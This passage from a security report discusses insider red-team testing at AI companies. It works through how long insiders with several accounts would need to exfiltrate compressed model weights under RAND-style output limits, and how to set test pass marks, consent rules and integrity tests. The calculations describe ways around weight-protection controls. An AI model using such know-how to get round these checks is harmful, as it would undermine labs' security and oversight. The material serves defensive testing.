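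At SL4, RAND says guards and digital systems should prevent any individual or pair from physically reaching the weights without further approval. Testing that rule requires at least two colluding insiders, and testing what happens when it fails requires more than two.

One recruited employee could also get around a two-person rule by stealing a colleague's password and approving her own request. RAND's 24-hour delay on changes at SL4 is partly meant to stop an attacker who controls several employees' devices from using them to approve something overnight. A good one-insider test therefore lets the red team try to take over a second account.

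### How long a slow theft would take

The newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of leading AI companies at roughly SL3. For the SL3 interface that limits how much data researchers can take out, RAND suggests allowing each researcher 1 GB a month and capping the number of accounts at a fixed figure, such as 50.

That allowance is generous for someone who only reads results. RAND estimates that a person can read at most about 100 bits per second, which comes to about 7 megabytes in a 160-hour working month, and the allowance is about 140 times that.

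Suppose a model takes up 1 TB (1,000 GB) and stores each weight in 16 bits. Models still work fairly well with 4 bits per weight, so a thief could round the weights off and copy only a quarter of the data, or 250 GB. The time this takes is:

months = size of the copy in GB ÷ (number of accounts × GB per account per month)

One account would need 250 months, nearly 21 years. Five would need 50 months, and all 50 would need five.

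RAND advises companies to allow a larger margin, because a thief may find other ways to shrink the copy. Some models consist of many partly separate components, and even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. RAND suggests assuming that a useful copy is at most a tenth the size of the model, which here means 100 GB or less.

| What the thief copies | One account | Five accounts | Fifty accounts |
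|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model, 1,000 GB | 1,000 months | 200 months | 20 months |
| Every weight at 4 bits, 250 GB | 250 months | 50 months | 5 months |
| A tenth of the original size, 100 GB | 100 months | 20 months | 2 months |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits, 62.5 GB | 63 months | 13 months | 5 to 6 weeks |

The last column is a reason to test administrators. An adversary is unlikely to recruit 50 researchers, but one administrator might be able to use 50 accounts, create more or remove the limit.

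RAND's figures conflict for a model of this size. Its example of a limit on total output is 1% of the weights a year, which would be 10 GB. But a single account allowed 1 GB a month could take 12 GB a year, and 50 accounts could take 600 GB. A company that adopts the monthly allowance therefore also needs a limit on the total. At SL4, RAND proposes a hardware-enforced limit of about 5% a year across all connections. For this model that is 50 GB, so copying 250 GB would take five years however many people helped.

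The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and seriously hinder legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues side with the supporters and want the hardware limit to prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt. They say this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need.

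### Setting a pass mark

An output limit gives defenders time to catch a thief, but they must do so well before the copy could be complete. Testers can use the calculation to turn that deadline into a pass mark.

The company first decides how long the model needs protection. A stolen model loses commercial value as better methods appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match the model after three years with about 4% of the original computing power. Three years is therefore reasonable for this example, although a model that could help someone build a weapon would need longer protection.

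One account can take at most 36 GB in 36 months, so a single researcher could not get the 100 GB copy this way even without monitoring. An adversary would need at least three accounts, or seven for the 250 GB copy. Five accounts could get 100 GB in the same period if each took about 0.56 GB a month. The company's monitoring therefore has to detect five people each using a little over half their allowance, but it doesn't have to detect five people each using a tenth.

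The defenders could pass if they identify the theft and stop it before 25 GB has left, which is a quarter of the 100 GB copy and a tenth of the 250 GB one. At full speed, five accounts would take five months to remove that much, and fifty would take about two weeks. At the slower speed, five accounts would take nine months. Testers could choose a different fraction, but a limit on the amount works better than a deadline because the time allowed then shortens as the number of accounts grows.

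A 12-week test would be too short to show that the defenders had failed the five-account scenario, because the testers could send only about 14 GB in that time. The defenders would pass if they stopped the testers before the test ended. If they noticed nothing, the company could leave a script running until the fifth month at little cost. It could also insert nine months of invented transfers into old records, as the Carnegie Mellon researchers did with their fictional thefts. Inserting records would test the detection software, but not whether anyone responds.

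This pass mark doesn't suit employees exempt from the limit, such as the 20 people who may make full copies at SL3. *AI Security Priorities* warns that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. When a test simulates someone who can move data that fast, it should count as passed only if the company blocks the copy before it leaves.

### Consent, privacy and employment law

A volunteer should have written permission for everything in the plan, be able to stop at any time, and know that the result won't affect her job. Her colleagues have not volunteered, but they may approve a false request or tell her something in confidence, and the red team may read their messages. The plan should specify what the testers may look at and who deletes it afterwards.

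The company should also involve its lawyers before the test. The NIST guidance on insider threat programmes that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce calls for legal advice on monitoring and warns that using personnel records could raise serious privacy concerns. Monitoring laws also vary between countries, so a test that is lawful at one office may be unlawful at another.

A company can prepare staff by telling everyone that such tests happen, without saying when. In the SL5 draft, even employees at the lowest sensitivity levels acknowledge that the company monitors them, and those at the third level agree to report foreign contacts. Thiergart and colleagues don't mention insider tests in these agreements, but adding a sentence about them would make the tests much fairer and only slightly less surprising.

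### Why not test employees' honesty?

A company could offer real employees a fake bribe and see who accepts. This would be one form of the integrity testing that RAND recommends at SL4.

Two other reports give reason to share RAND's doubts about how well such tests predict behaviour. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that personnel security specialists struggle to find valid signs that someone is becoming an insider risk. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), a report on nuclear sites from the US national laboratory PNNL, adds that data are scarce and that the threats are subtle and adapt. With few known insiders to compare with, it is hard to tell whether an integrity test works.

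Even a fairly accurate test would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose two of a company's 2,000 employees are working for an adversary, and a test catches 80% of such people but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 100 innocent employees, and only about one in 60 of the people it flagged would be working for an adversary. INSA similarly cautions against treating every disengaged employee as a threat.

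A fake bribe could also create the resentment that recruiters look for. If somebody accepts, the company has to decide whether to dismiss them for taking a bribe it staged. Testing whether staff report a suspicious approach avoids most of these problems, and the company can improve reporting through training.

None of these exercises measures how likely recruitment is, and public cases offer little evidence. *AI Security Priorities* cites the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, so insider theft from AI companies happens. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025.

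Fake offers could not rule out that some employees would accept a real one. If a company made fake offers to 100 randomly chosen employees and all of them refused, the formula used earlier for failed attacks would put the share who might accept at no more than about 3%. In a company of 1,000, that could still be 30 people, and a real recruiter would look for them instead of asking at random.
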